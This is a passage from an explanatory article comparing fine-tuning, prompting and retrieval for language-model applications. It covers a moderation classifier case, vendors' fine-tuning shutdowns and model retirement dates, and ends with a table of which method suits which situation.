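The 1% figure compares only running costs and excludes the cost of labelling hundreds of thousands of examples. A company that already moderates content may have those labels, but others would have to pay for them. The F1 comparison also slightly favours the fine-tuned model. That model gives each item a score, and Gibson and Elmalaha reported the best F1 from any cut-off, while most of the commercial models gave only a yes or no. With 10,000 examples this advantage is probably small, and the ranking was nearly the same on other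 measures.

The score also lets Airbnb reduce false alarms in its own model by raising the cut-off, though the model will then miss more violations. With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82, so 18 of every 100 items it flagged were legitimate. Reducing those false alarms would mean rewriting the prompt, which might not have the intended effect.

A classifier avoids most of the problems that fine-tuning causes in open-ended writing. Its output is a single label, so it can't get stuck in a loop or overuse the same phrases, and its users want consistent answers. Losing the ability to write poems or do arithmetic doesn't matter because it isn't used for those tasks. It can still be wrong, but its errors are easy to count when the correct labels are known. The success at Airbnb therefore gives little reason to expect the same from a fine-tuned chatbot. Google Cloud likewise recommends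 supervised fine-tuning mainly where the output is simple and easy to define, as in classification or extracting names from a document.

A classifier also goes out of date when the rules change. For tasks that change from week to week, Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model with a good prompt.

### Which models can developers still fine-tune?

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop all new training jobs. OpenAI's reason, according to an email quoted by the software company Tessl, is that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models".

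Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only two models with fine-tuning prices on its current list. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, will keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, but new customers had to start fine-tuning by the end of March 2026. Google still offers fine-tuning for several Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, though it lists no training price for Gemini 4. Its tuned models may expire with their base models too. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a post on Google's developer forum, Cristobal reported seeing the same expiry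 date for both.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, because a developer who keeps a copy of the weights can keep running the model. Someone who doesn't want to manage the hardware can rent it. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models including Llama 3.3 70B and GLM 4.7 Flash, and Thinking Machines sells training on open-weight models by the token. If a hosted service doesn't let customers download the trained weights, the model may still disappear when the service drops it, so this is worth checking beforehand.

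A model's retirement also affects people who only write prompts, but it usually makes less work for them. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 3,933 code changes on GitHub tied to commercial models that have been shut down. Most of the changes were made after the shutdown. The median change added 6 lines in applications that only used prompts and 693 in those that used fine-tuning. However, only 62 applications were fine-tuned, and in a smaller, hand-checked sample, the medians for fine-tuned and other complex applications ranged from 224 to 411 lines. Line counts also leave out the work of retraining and retesting.

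Developers who rely on prompts may need to do more than change the model's name, though, because a new model may follow the old prompt differently. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the old model's shutdown date. Some of those applications had been failing without anyone noticing, including one that identified every dog as a golden retriever. A saved test set lets a developer check a replacement before the deadline, and it is just as useful for deciding whether a newer model still needs fine-tuning.

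### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Low traffic, or a task that changes every week | A capable model with a short prompt | Rules that conflict as the prompt grows |
| A tone that a few words can describe | An instruction, then varied examples | Exaggeration, and habits copied from the examples |
| A style that is easier to show than to describe | Fine-tuning on plenty of varied text | Loops, copied passages and inconsistent details |
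| A persona that has to survive pressure from users | Fine-tuning, if a system prompt fails the test | Agreement with false beliefs |
| Missing facts, or facts that change | Retrieval | Outdated passages and failed searches |
| Stable facts that the model has to use without a search | Fine-tuning on rephrasings, reversals and inferences, mixed with familiar facts | New errors about facts it used to know |
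| Many different ideas for the same request | A prompt that asks for several answers at once | Weaker answers late in the list |
| High-volume sorting with stable categories | A small fine-tuned open-weight model | New kinds of input and changes in the rules |
| A good prompt that is too long or slow | Caching, then context distillation | Faults copied from the prompted answers |
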